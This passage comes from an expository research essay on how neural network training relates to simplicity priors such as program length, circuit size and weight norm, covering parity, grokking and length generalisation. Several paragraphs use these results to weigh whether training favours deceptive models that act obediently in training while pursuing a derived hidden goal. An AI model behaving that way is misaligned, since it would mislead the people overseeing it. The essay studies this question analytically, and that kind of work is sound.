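The last case resembles a neuron that is idle if either its incoming or its outgoing parameter is zero. The solutions form two lines, and the point where they cross is a *singularity*, meaning that the set of solutions is not a smooth curve there. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) applies this geometry to programs. In a suitable continuous space of programs, the correct ones are singularities, and the length of the shortest correct one limits how large λ can be. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), by Daniel Murfet and William Troiani, continues this work.

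With limited data, a low λ can also mislead a learner. The 2021 paper describes "siren minima", regions that fit the data slightly worse than the correct program but have so much volume that they attract the learner anyway. It suggests changing the programming language as a remedy, because this changes the geometry and therefore which regions attract the learner.

*From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 Goodfire post by Lucius Bushnaq, explains why volume and program length should be related. Suppose every program is exactly 100 bits long and has the same weight. If the machine uses only the first ten bits to compute some function, the other 90 can be anything, so 2^90 of the 2^100 programs compute that function, a share of 2^(−10). A function that needs 13 bits gets a share of 2^(−13). Equal weights on padded programs therefore give the usual length prior. Free parameters in a network correspond to the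 ignored bits.

Bushnaq then bounds the errors of a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all parameter settings. Pick any setting w. Let V be the share of parameter volume whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. After n examples,

the learner's total error ≤ the total error of w + nε + log₂(1/V)

For example, if one part in 2^1000 of the volume matches w to within 0.001 bits per example, then over 100,000 examples the learner's total error exceeds that of w by at most 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 bits.

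Singular learning theory normally assumes an unlimited supply of examples drawn from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq's bound needs neither assumption, so it still applies when a network trained on outdoor photographs sees indoor ones. But it requires the other settings to match w on all inputs, not just typical ones. Fewer settings do so, so he expects the corresponding learning coefficient to be at least as large as the ordinary one. The bound also gives little assurance against deception, since a total of 1,100 bits allows a few very serious mistakes.

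To show that a network's prior matches a program prior, Bushnaq would need to prove that each can imitate the other at little extra cost. He expects that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. He thinks the reverse is probably false for networks in general, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials. He tried without success to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a computer with limited time and memory.

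The obstacle is that unused neurons still restrict some of the network's parameters. Suppose each neuron stores one bit of a program. If the program is short, the surplus neurons must stay inactive, which a strongly negative bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) can ensure. Their other parameters can then vary widely, but not enough to overcome the bias, which must itself stay strongly negative. In Bushnaq's attempted proofs, program length was therefore multiplied by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 would count every bit twice, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does. Musat also doubts this connection. His preliminary investigations suggest that common priors over weights, such as the bell curve, are unlikely to reproduce Solomonoff's prior when we average over all settings.

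Researchers also disagree about whether singularities control the volume in realistic networks. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* discusses a theory in which the volume depends mainly on the very large number of parameters. Under this theory, each neuron's incoming parameters behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the network gets roughly the right answer because the neurons' individual errors average out. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm this prediction to a first approximation. If that holds generally, the volume of a solution would depend mostly on the number of neurons and the distribution their parameters follow, and much less on the geometry around any single compact program.

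### The preference depends on the architecture

Simplicity in all these results is relative to what the network's parts can do easily. In the 81-setting network, max(x, 0) has five times as many settings as the function x, which most people would call simpler. The reason is that each neuron applies the rule "replace negative numbers with zero". This rule is the network's *activation function*, and replacing it changes the counts:

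| Function | Neurons that replace negatives with zero | Neurons that leave numbers unchanged | Neurons that take the absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 33 | 33 |
| max(x, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| \|x\| | 2 | 0 | 20 |

With the training pairs (2, 2) and (5, 5), the first network most often outputs 0 for the input −3, the second always outputs −3, and the third always outputs 3. All three learners sample uniformly from the settings that fit the pairs, so the outputs differ only because the activation functions differ.

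*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined this dependence in larger networks, using random networks that weren't required to fit any data. These networks tended to compute simple functions by several measures, but how strongly they did so depended on the architecture and the activation function. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from particular designs, including popular ones, rather than from neural networks in general.

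Training starts from random parameters, and a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that the most important prior is how likely a function or subcircuit is under that starting distribution. The argument relies on the theory of extremely wide networks. As the width grows without limit, training changes each neuron less and less, and the network mostly learns how to combine the features it had at the start. A small or fast circuit that was unlikely to appear at the start would then have almost no influence on the output, however well it predicted.

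Real networks have finite width and learn new features, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them. The commenter still identifies a gap in the case for circuit priors, because a circuit's size alone doesn't determine how likely it is to appear at random. The commenter also suggests changing the prior by writing some useful circuits into the network by hand and setting the remaining parameters at random, then checking whether training uses those circuits.

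### Length, size, depth or time

Whether a network's prior resembles program length or circuit size depends largely on how often the network reuses its parameters. For example, the rule 30 task from earlier updates a row of 64 cells 48 times, and each cell update takes five gates. A network can implement each gate with a few neurons.

| Network | What it reuses | Gates for which it needs parameters |
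|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Nothing | 15,360 |
| Convolutional | The same parameters for every cell | 240 |
| Looped and convolutional | The same parameters for every cell and every round | 5, plus those that control the loop |

The first figure is the size of the whole circuit, and the last is close to the length of a short program. Most real architectures lie somewhere in between, so neither a pure length prior nor a pure circuit-size prior should describe them exactly. The theoretical results differ in the same way:

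| Result | Cost that it supports | Learner that it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Jacot | Circuit size, possibly squared, along with smoothness | One that minimises a special weight norm |
| Musat | Program length | One that finds the smallest weight norm in a looped network |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Number of parameters that the function needs | One that draws random networks until one fits |
| Bushnaq | Parameter volume, which may track program length | One that averages over all parameter settings |

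Support for a penalty on depth is weak. The circuit count on the right-hand side of Jacot's theorem favours shallow circuits. Spreading the gates evenly over 192 layers multiplies the count by √192, or about 14. But Jacot thinks this preference probably comes from his method of proof. In the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, the teacher has the same number of layers as the large network, so the theorem doesn't compare shallow solutions with deep ones.

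None of the four results supports a separate penalty for running time. In a network of fixed size, every parameter setting takes the same time to run on ordinary hardware, even if most of the parameters are zero. Bushnaq limits how long his programs may run, but within that limit a slow program has the same weight as a fast one of equal length.

The arguments about deception therefore depend on which architecture developers train. In an earlier example, a deceptive program saved 2,000 bits by deriving its training objective instead of storing it, but ran for twice as long. Minimising weight norm favours the deceptive program if the norm tracks program length, as it does in Musat's looped networks. If the norm tracked circuit size closely, minimising it would favour the honest program, because the deceptive program's extra million steps would need additional gates. Jacot's bound is too loose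 to guarantee that result, since it allows the square of the smallest circuit size and the two circuits differ in size only by a factor of about two.

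## Cheap programs that gradient descent does not find

The learners in the previous section find the solution with the smallest norm, average over parameter settings or draw networks at random. Gradient descent has to reach its solution by small steps that each improve the score. There may be no such path to a program even if it takes little computation and fits in the network, and the standard example is parity.

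### A hidden parity

In a parity task with 64 input bits, the label is 1 if a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so n − 1 XOR gates compute the parity of n bits. Any subset therefore needs at most 63 gates, which can be arranged in a tree of depth six. A program needs 64 bits to specify the subset, plus a short loop, while a table of 1,000 training examples would need at least 1,000 bits. The parity program is therefore short and fast, and its circuit is small and shallow.

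Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of a random subset of their inputs. Each network had more than six times as many hidden neurons as it needed to compute any parity. Training became harder as the number of inputs grew, and at about 30 inputs the networks did no better than random guessing.

The gradient shows why. Write p(x) for the network's output and h(x) for the correct label, coded as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The derivative for a parameter w is then

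average of p(x) × ∂p/∂w − average of h(x) × ∂p/∂w

Only the right-hand term depends on the secret subset. It measures how strongly the correct parity correlates with the function ∂p/∂w. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and a single function can't correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all 2^64 parities add up to its mean square. For a typical subset, the correlation is therefore about 2^(−32) of the function's root-mean-square size, or one part in four billion. It would be lost to rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and estimating it would take around 2^64 random examples.

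Shalev-Shwartz et al. prove a general version for any collection of uncorrelated target functions. The variance of the gradient across the targets is at most G² divided by the number of targets, where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't solve the problem.

A nearly correct guess doesn't help either. If the subset has ten bits and a network has found nine, its answer is right only when the missing bit is 0, which happens half the time.

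The examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset. Each one is a linear equation that gives the subset's parity, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset quickly, and with 74 random examples it fails less than once in a thousand attempts. The problem is hard for gradient descent only if the subset is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

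Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that the difficulty comes from averaging. Gradient descent that averages over large batches, with a little noise, can't learn random parities efficiently, whatever its starting parameters. Training on one example at a time can, if the starting network is built so that its updates carry out another learning algorithm. This exception has little bearing on ordinary training, which starts from random parameters. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random parameters fails on targets like these, even without noise.

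### How the difficulty grows with the subset

The search is easier if only k of the n bits matter. The *statistical query* model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced, describes learners that see only averages over the data, each with an error of up to τ. A gradient from a large batch is a list of such averages, one for each parameter. By the argument above, a single average can have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities. If the correct parity isn't among them, the learner may get the same answer that random labels would give. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, and the learner needs roughly

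(number of subsets of size k) × τ² queries

For a fixed k, the number of subsets grows as n^k. With 50 inputs, the figures are as follows:

| Relevant bits | XOR gates | Possible subsets | Fewest examples that could identify the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 19,600 | 15 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 billion | 34 |
| 20 | 19 | 47 trillion | 46 |

Going from 3 relevant bits to 20 adds 17 gates to the circuit but multiplies the number of subsets by more than two billion. A prior based on circuit size would hardly distinguish between the two tasks, while gradient descent may solve the 3-bit task in minutes and never solve the 20-bit one.

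Real networks do learn the small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested a wide range of architectures on problems with 10 to 30 inputs (n) and two to four relevant bits (k). In nearly every configuration, at least a fifth of the runs with a suitable learning rate succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to what the query bound allows, though it grew faster for larger n.

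The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and that training amplifies this difference long before the loss falls. If training were a blind search, some runs would have succeeded almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues also point out that random networks almost never correlate with a parity of a few bits. The preference for small subsets therefore comes from the training process and can't be inferred from the random starting networks.

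### Functions that no efficient learner can find

Gaussian elimination solves parity where gradient descent fails, but no efficient method can learn a *pseudorandom function* if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A secret key selects one function from a large family, and anyone with the key can compute that function using a small circuit. Without the key, no efficient program that sees inputs and outputs can tell the function from a random one. A learner that predicted new outputs better than chance could tell them apart, so no efficient learner can make such predictions.

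Suppose a 5,000-bit program, including a 256-bit key, computes the outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3, .... By the error bound for Solomonoff's prior, M makes at most 5,000 errors on this sequence, however long the sequence is. If the program takes 2^40 steps to produce the whole sequence, S_Kt makes at most 5,040 errors. An efficient learner would keep getting about half of the answers wrong. The speed priors have the same problem as M because they penalise the time it takes to *run* the program, and the difficulty here is finding it.

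Even a function that looks simple can be hard to learn. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) assume that very simple pseudorandom generators exist. They show that, under this assumption, no efficient training method can learn to reproduce the labels that some small, shallow neural networks give to inputs drawn from a bell curve.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

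Researchers also directly study the search for programs that take little compute. In the *minimum circuit size problem* (MCSP), you get the full table of a function's outputs and a number s, and you have to decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes it.

Checking a proposed circuit against the table is easy, so MCSP is in the class NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) still lists whether MCSP is NP-hard as a major open problem. *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (Murray and Williams, 2017) describes a fast method for MCSP as very unlikely, because it would rule out pseudorandom functions.

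Proving that MCSP is NP-hard is difficult because the usual kind of proof would give a fixed recipe for turning a logical formula with no solution into an explicit function that needs a large circuit, and nobody can name such a function. There is still evidence that MCSP is NP-hard. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2025 result in which Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Ilango derive hardness for an approximate version from several strong but plausible assumptions.

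A learner's problem is closer to *partial* MCSP, because its training data fill in only a small part of the truth table and the circuit has to match only those entries. Hirahara (2022) proved that this version is NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. He avoided the obstacle by letting the reduction make random choices, since a random function nearly always needs a large circuit. He also showed that even finding a circuit reasonably close to the smallest is hard.

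Hirahara proved a similar result for short, fast programs, which also involves hidden parities. Telling two kinds of dataset apart is NP-hard. In one, a short and fast program computes a parity that fits every example. In the other, no program of that length, or even somewhat longer, does noticeably better than guessing, even with unlimited time. Gaussian elimination easily finds *some* parity that fits, so fitting the data can be easy even when finding a short program that fits is hard. The four-step prediction assumes that training finds the short program.

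These theorems concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no efficient training method finds the cheapest program for every dataset. But they don't identify which datasets are hard, and Hirahara's proof builds its hard datasets with techniques from cryptography. Photographs and ordinary text may be much easier. Nobody has proved that NP problems are hard on average if they are hard at all, though Hirahara observes that a moderately stronger version of his theorem would prove it.

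The success of neural networks also doesn't imply that natural data are easy in the relevant sense. A network that recognises faces shows that training can find a good program, but not that the program is close to the shortest or the smallest. Nobody knows what the shortest program for recognising faces looks like.

### Tasks whose shortest solution we know

Some artificial tasks do have a known short solution, so researchers can check whether training finds it. Several experiments use *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They compare ordinary training with a *description-length* objective, which minimises

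bits to describe the network + bits to encode the data with its help

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies one simple language and a network that represents its rule exactly. This network was not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with a penalty on the absolute or squared size of the weights, or with common techniques such as stopping training early. It was an optimum when the objective was description length.

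For example, suppose a rule produces an a with probability 0.3, but 310 of the 1,000 symbols in the training data are a's. The usual objectives favour a network that predicts 0.31, because it fits the data slightly better and a penalty on the size of the weights is almost the same for both predictions. Description length favours 0.3, because predicting 0.31 saves only about a third of a bit on the data, while the extra digit takes more than three bits to write down.

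Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect solutions to formal languages. Training moved the networks away from these solutions, whether it used either of the usual weight penalties or none. The perfect solutions scored better on description length than the approximations. This result is consistent with Musat's theorem, which links the smallest weight norm to program length, because the theorem compares only networks that compute a given function exactly. In these experiments, training could sacrifice exactness for a better fit to the sample.

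In those experiments, the problem was the usual objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, by Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google, tests whether a better objective is enough. To prove that the objectives from the previous section exist, Shaw and colleagues set up a transformer as an interpreter that reads a program from extra positions added to its input.

Shaw and colleagues need a training objective with usable gradients, so they give each parameter a range of likely values instead of a single value. A parameter that doesn't affect the output can keep a wide range and adds no bits. Parameters that cluster around a few values add few bits, because they can be described together.

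They tested this objective on the parity of all the input bits. They trained transformers from random parameters and also from parameters translated from a short program. The test strings differed in length from the training strings.

| Starting parameters | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
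| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Translated program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective favoured the right solution, whose description was about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random parameters didn't get near it. The subset of relevant bits wasn't secret, so the argument about hidden parities doesn't explain the failure. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues found that the parameters had gathered into one broad cluster instead of several narrow ones, and they suspect that this prevents further compression. A better training method might avoid this problem, but with current methods, even an explicit penalty on description length doesn't ensure that training finds a short program.

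### What training learns first

If the program that needs the least computation is a poor guide to what training will find, the order in which a network learns may be a better one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of a network's progress early in training, and the network learned more complex functions later.

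The simplest model of this has one input x, two parameters a and b, and the output a × b × x. The correct output is s × x, so s is the strength of the pattern to learn. If a and b start out equal, their product u changes over time t as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to zero, it grows very slowly, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter. The network takes about ln(s/u₀)/(2s) units of time to half learn the pattern, where u₀ is the starting value of u. If u₀ is one millionth, a pattern of strength 1 takes about 7 units of time, and a pattern of strength 0.1 takes about 58. A network with a separate pair of parameters for each pattern learns the strong one, makes almost no progress for a while, and then learns the weak one. Both patterns take two parameters, so a prior that counts parameters would not predict this order.

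In each flat stretch the network is near a saddle, so researchers call the process *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the case of deep linear networks in 2014, and recent work extends the theory to more realistic networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that the escape from the first saddle has a low-rank bias, meaning a layer at first uses only a few combinations of its inputs.

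The order also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) is about the simplicity bias of such algorithms. Muon, a newer algorithm, changes all directions in a layer at similar rates. If the parameters for both patterns in the model above grew at the same rate, the network would finish learning the weak pattern first, because that pattern's parameters have less far to grow. The network and data would be the same, so no ranking of programs by size or running time could predict the difference.

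*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, written in 2023 by a group of researchers mentored by Hubinger, turns this into a rival prediction. It argues that training repeatedly takes the easiest available improvement and then builds on it. Suppose one solution has two parts with ten yes-or-no settings each, and each part reduces the loss by itself. Another solution needs only 15 settings, but it doesn't reduce the loss until all of them are right. Trial and error would take at most 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 attempts to find the two-part solution and up to 2^15 = 32,768 to find the shorter one, so training would probably find the two-part solution even though it is longer.

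Under the proposal, networks should therefore contain many shallow rules working side by side. A penalty on depth would have a similar effect, but here a long chain of steps may still develop, because later parts can use the outputs of earlier ones. The evidence is mixed. In a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, the parts often appeared in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely under a purely greedy search.

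An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much partial progress matters in training. Each input was a set of images of sloping lines, and the label depended on whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When they also trained part of the network to recognise the slope in each image, the network did better after 2,500 steps than it did after 20,000 steps of training on the final label alone. The gap grew quickly with the number of images per input. The extra labels didn't change the target program, but they let training reach it in stages.

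### When an early solution blocks a later one

What a network learns first may stop it from learning more. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. Scrambling the complex features made no difference to their performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

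The low-hanging-fruit experiment had a different result. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either was enough to work out the label, but the network learned to use both. The researchers explain this with a simplified calculation. If each feature settles 90 per cent of cases and leaves the rest to guesswork, using both leaves only 1 per cent unsettled, which cuts the loss to about a tenth compared with using one. The second feature helps because it corrects errors left by the first, whereas the simple feature in the 2020 data left no errors to correct.

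Other features may remain learnable even when a network doesn't use them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, trained further models on features that earlier models hadn't used, and the combined models were more robust to noise. Training the same network for longer may not have this effect. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that simplicity bias can become extreme late in training, and suggests that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to new tasks.

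The order of learning therefore overturns a prediction from the cheapest program when two conditions hold:

- Training can build a costlier program in stages that each reduce the loss, and can't do the same for the cheapest one.
- Once the network has the costlier program, no downhill path leads from it to the cheapest.

If weight decay creates a gentle slope in the loss from the program that needs more computation to the one that needs less, the learner may still find the second program after enough training, as predicted. The prediction also holds when the program that needs the least computation is the first one training reaches.

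Similar training runs can all reach the same solution, which Hubinger calls low path dependence, and still miss the cheapest program. In the model with two patterns, the data determine the order in which ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns, so nearly every run goes through the same stages.

The order in which a network learns could make deceptive programs more or less likely. The deletion argument involves removing a group of 10,000 gates that always outputs "yes" in training. Removing them all at once leaves the score unchanged, so the training error does not push gradient descent to begin removing them. Weight decay would push these gates towards zero, but partly shrinking them might make their output less steady and worsen performance. A network could then keep gates used for deception that no minimal circuit would contain.

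Gradient descent would also have to find a path to the checking and rederiving deceivers. A network with the rederiving deceiver's simple goal, but without the reasoning that makes obedience useful, would perform badly in training. If the goal and the reasoning had to appear together, training might never find this program, even if a length prior ranked it first. But a capable model may learn to reason about its situation because this helps with many ordinary tasks, and it would then lack only the goal.

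## Predictions tested on trained networks

Training sometimes finds the program that needs the least computation. For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out which solution some measure of computation favours and compared it with what trained networks do. In the most convincing tests, they made the prediction before seeing the networks' behaviour. Other studies explained behaviour already observed, which is easier because researchers can choose a measure that fits it.

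### A search for short, fast descriptions of networks

Schmidhuber published the earliest test in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). Many learning algorithms already tried to find simple networks, but he thought their measures of simplicity were weaker than those based on Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior. His search ran programs that write out a network's weights, favouring short and fast programs, and didn't use gradient descent.

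Suppose a network has 100 weights of eight bits each. A program that stores them directly needs at least 800 bits. If all the weights are equal, a 40-bit program might write them in 256 steps, giving a Kt value of 40 + log₂ 256 = 48. A search in order of increasing Kt therefore reaches the network with equal weights long before a typical one.

In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber changed the language in which programs describe networks. The original language resembled assembly code, while theirs describes the weights as a sum of waves, so a network whose weights vary smoothly gets a short description. They report that the search quickly found low-complexity networks that generalised extremely well. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) later reproduced the experiments in Python.

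The search is designed to favour networks with low Kt complexity, so its success is evidence that such networks generalise well when the task has a simple rule. It can't show whether gradient descent also favours them.

### Memorising or computing modular addition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tested a prediction about ordinary training. Their main task was adding two numbers modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. A small transformer trained on some of the pairs often learns them perfectly but fails on the others. If training continues for much longer, it may suddenly get the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

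The explanation involves two "circuits", or mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training pairs, and the other, more general one computes the sum. For each pair, the network scores every possible answer, and a higher score for the right answer lowers the training loss. Weight decay penalises large weights, so Varma and colleagues rank circuits by *efficiency*, the size of the scores a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Grokking occurs when the network learns the memorising circuit faster but the general circuit is more efficient, so training gradually shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

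This account implies a *critical dataset size*, because memorising another pair takes extra weight, while the general circuit already handles every pair. To use invented numbers, if memorising takes one unit of weight norm per training pair and the general circuit always takes 1,400, memorising needs less weight norm below 1,400 pairs and more above. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it doesn't move the threshold.

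Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and then tested them on transformers with one layer:

- *Efficiency.* Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and they needed larger weights for the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used only the general circuit didn't.
- *Ungrokking.* They trained a network on all the pairs until it generalised perfectly, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed.
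- *No effect of weight decay on the threshold.* The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.
- *Semi-grokking.* Near the threshold, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and only middling accuracy. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly did so. One reached 83 per cent.

The theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't strictly require it, so the fourth result is the weakest support. Ungrokking is much stronger evidence, because these networks had already learned the general solution and saw no new examples, yet they went back to memorising once that became more efficient. The ranking by efficiency therefore predicted the outcome whichever solution the network had learned first. Varma and colleagues found the same behaviour on many other tasks.

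The threshold doesn't fit a length prior based on ordinary code. Storing one answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits. If a program for modular addition takes 200 bits, it is shorter than a table of more than about 30 answers, so a length prior should give it more weight than the table. Varma and colleagues chose a range starting at 1,500 pairs because it was somewhat above their estimated threshold, so the real threshold seems to be dozens of times higher than 30. Relative to a stored answer, the rule apparently takes far more to encode in a transformer's weights than in ordinary code.

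Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, which this explanation doesn't cover. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours efficient circuits. Efficiency also varied considerably between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that generalised. The predicted outcome may also take a very long time to appear, because the time a network needs to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

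### Which algorithm the network uses

Weight norm can also explain how the general circuit works. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that transformers trained on modular addition place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. For addition modulo 7, 5 and 4 sit at about 257 and 206 degrees. Their angles add to 463 degrees, which is the same direction as 103 degrees, where 2 sits. The numbers can also be arranged so that counting from 0 to 7 goes around the circle more than once, and the number of turns is called the *frequency*.

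In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn this method. The *margin* is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Very weak weight decay favours the solution with the largest margin for a fixed weight norm, provided training finds the best solution. Margin is close to efficiency, because both are higher when a network produces a large output with a small weight norm.

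They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. The cost was a special norm based on the cubes of the neurons' sizes. For a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they proved that every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

1. Each neuron uses a single frequency.
2. Every one of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in some neuron.

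A neuron contributes more for the same weight norm when it uses a single frequency, because its contribution is a product of three sets of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. If it splits its squared norm evenly between two frequencies, each set of weights shrinks by a factor of √2 at each frequency, so each frequency contributes 1/(2√2) as much as before. Together, the two contribute about 71 per cent of what a single frequency would.

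The whole network benefits from many frequencies because their errors cancel. With p = 71 and one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores cos(360°/71) ≈ 0.996, a gap of about 0.004. If we average the scores over all 35 frequencies, every wrong answer scores −1/70, and the gap grows to about 1.014.

Trained networks of this kind approached the predicted margin and had both properties. The match was less exact in a network with the usual activation function and ordinary weight decay, where the strongest frequency typically made up about 90 per cent of a neuron's power instead of all of it. The circular method was already known, so the theorem mainly explains an earlier finding, but it also adds exact predictions about the margin and the frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the result to sums of more than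 two numbers. For four numbers modulo 47, the extended theorem requires 2,944 neurons, and a trained network of that size showed the expected pattern.

Small transformers don't always follow the theorem. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes a type that uses only a handful of frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers an explanation for the circular method that doesn't rely on the margin. It derives similar features from the path of training, in which a network learns one frequency at a time, passing near a saddle point each time. Finding these features in a network therefore doesn't show that training minimised a cost.

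Different networks also solve the task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two algorithms, both of which place the numbers on circles:

- *Clock* multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles.
- *Pizza* averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at half the total angle. It then doubles that angle, using absolute values instead of multiplication.

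When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average lies near the centre, so Pizza's scores for them are weak. It needs other frequencies, where the same numbers lie closer together. But Pizza uses absolute values, which standard networks compute more easily than products of two inputs. Small transformers with *constant attention*, which give fixed weights to the input positions, learn Pizza. To predict which of the two algorithms appears, a complexity measure has to reflect which operations an architecture makes easy.

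*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. Whether networks "learn the same program" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the program is.

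### Short programs that work at every length

Modular addition has a fixed set of possible inputs. Many other tasks are defined for inputs of any length, so researchers can train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. Success on the longer inputs is called *length generalisation*.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that transformers tend to learn the program that fits their training data and is shortest when written in a suitable language. They used *RASP-L*, a restricted version of RASP, a language designed to match a transformer's operations. A RASP program has no loops or branches. It can apply a function to each position in the input, or gather information from earlier positions as an attention layer does. RASP-L removes operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. In particular, a program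 can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions.

The RASP-L proposal is a length prior with the transformer as its reference machine. Each line of RASP-L takes at most one layer, and the language has no loops, so a short program is also shallow, meaning it needs few consecutive steps. Even if program length predicts well, we therefore can't tell whether transformers favour short programs or shallow ones.

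Copying a string shows how small changes to a task affect the prediction. If the prompt is "d a c b" and the network has already written "d a", a short program can find the "a" in the prompt and write the symbol after it, "c". This works at any length if no symbol repeats. But if the prompt is "a b a a b" and the network has written "a b a", the next symbol should be "a", and the prompt contains three copies of "a", two of them followed by "b". The program would have to calculate that the fourth symbol comes next, which takes arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

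The results matched the predictions. Transformers trained to copy strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but when strings contained only two kinds of symbol, the networks failed on longer ones. Counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol also have short RASP-L programs, and networks generalised well on all three. On counting, networks trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols were nearly perfect at 100. Zhou and colleagues could find no simple RASP-L program for addition or parity, and accuracy on both was no better than chance when inputs were only five symbols longer than those in training.

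People already knew that transformers struggle with parity and addition, so those two results weren't a severe test. Zhou and colleagues then changed the tasks in ways that should make the shortest program longer or shorter:

| Change to the task | Shortest program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with a label on each digit, answer in the usual order | Long | No generalisation to 50 digits when carries run through the whole number |
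| The same, with the last digit of the answer first | Shorter | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training on more than 40 |
| Parity, with the running result written out | Short | All runs perfect at length 50 after training on 40 |
| Most common symbol, with intermediate steps written out | Longer than without the steps | Worse than without the steps |

The last case is the most informative, because writing out intermediate steps might seem certain to help.

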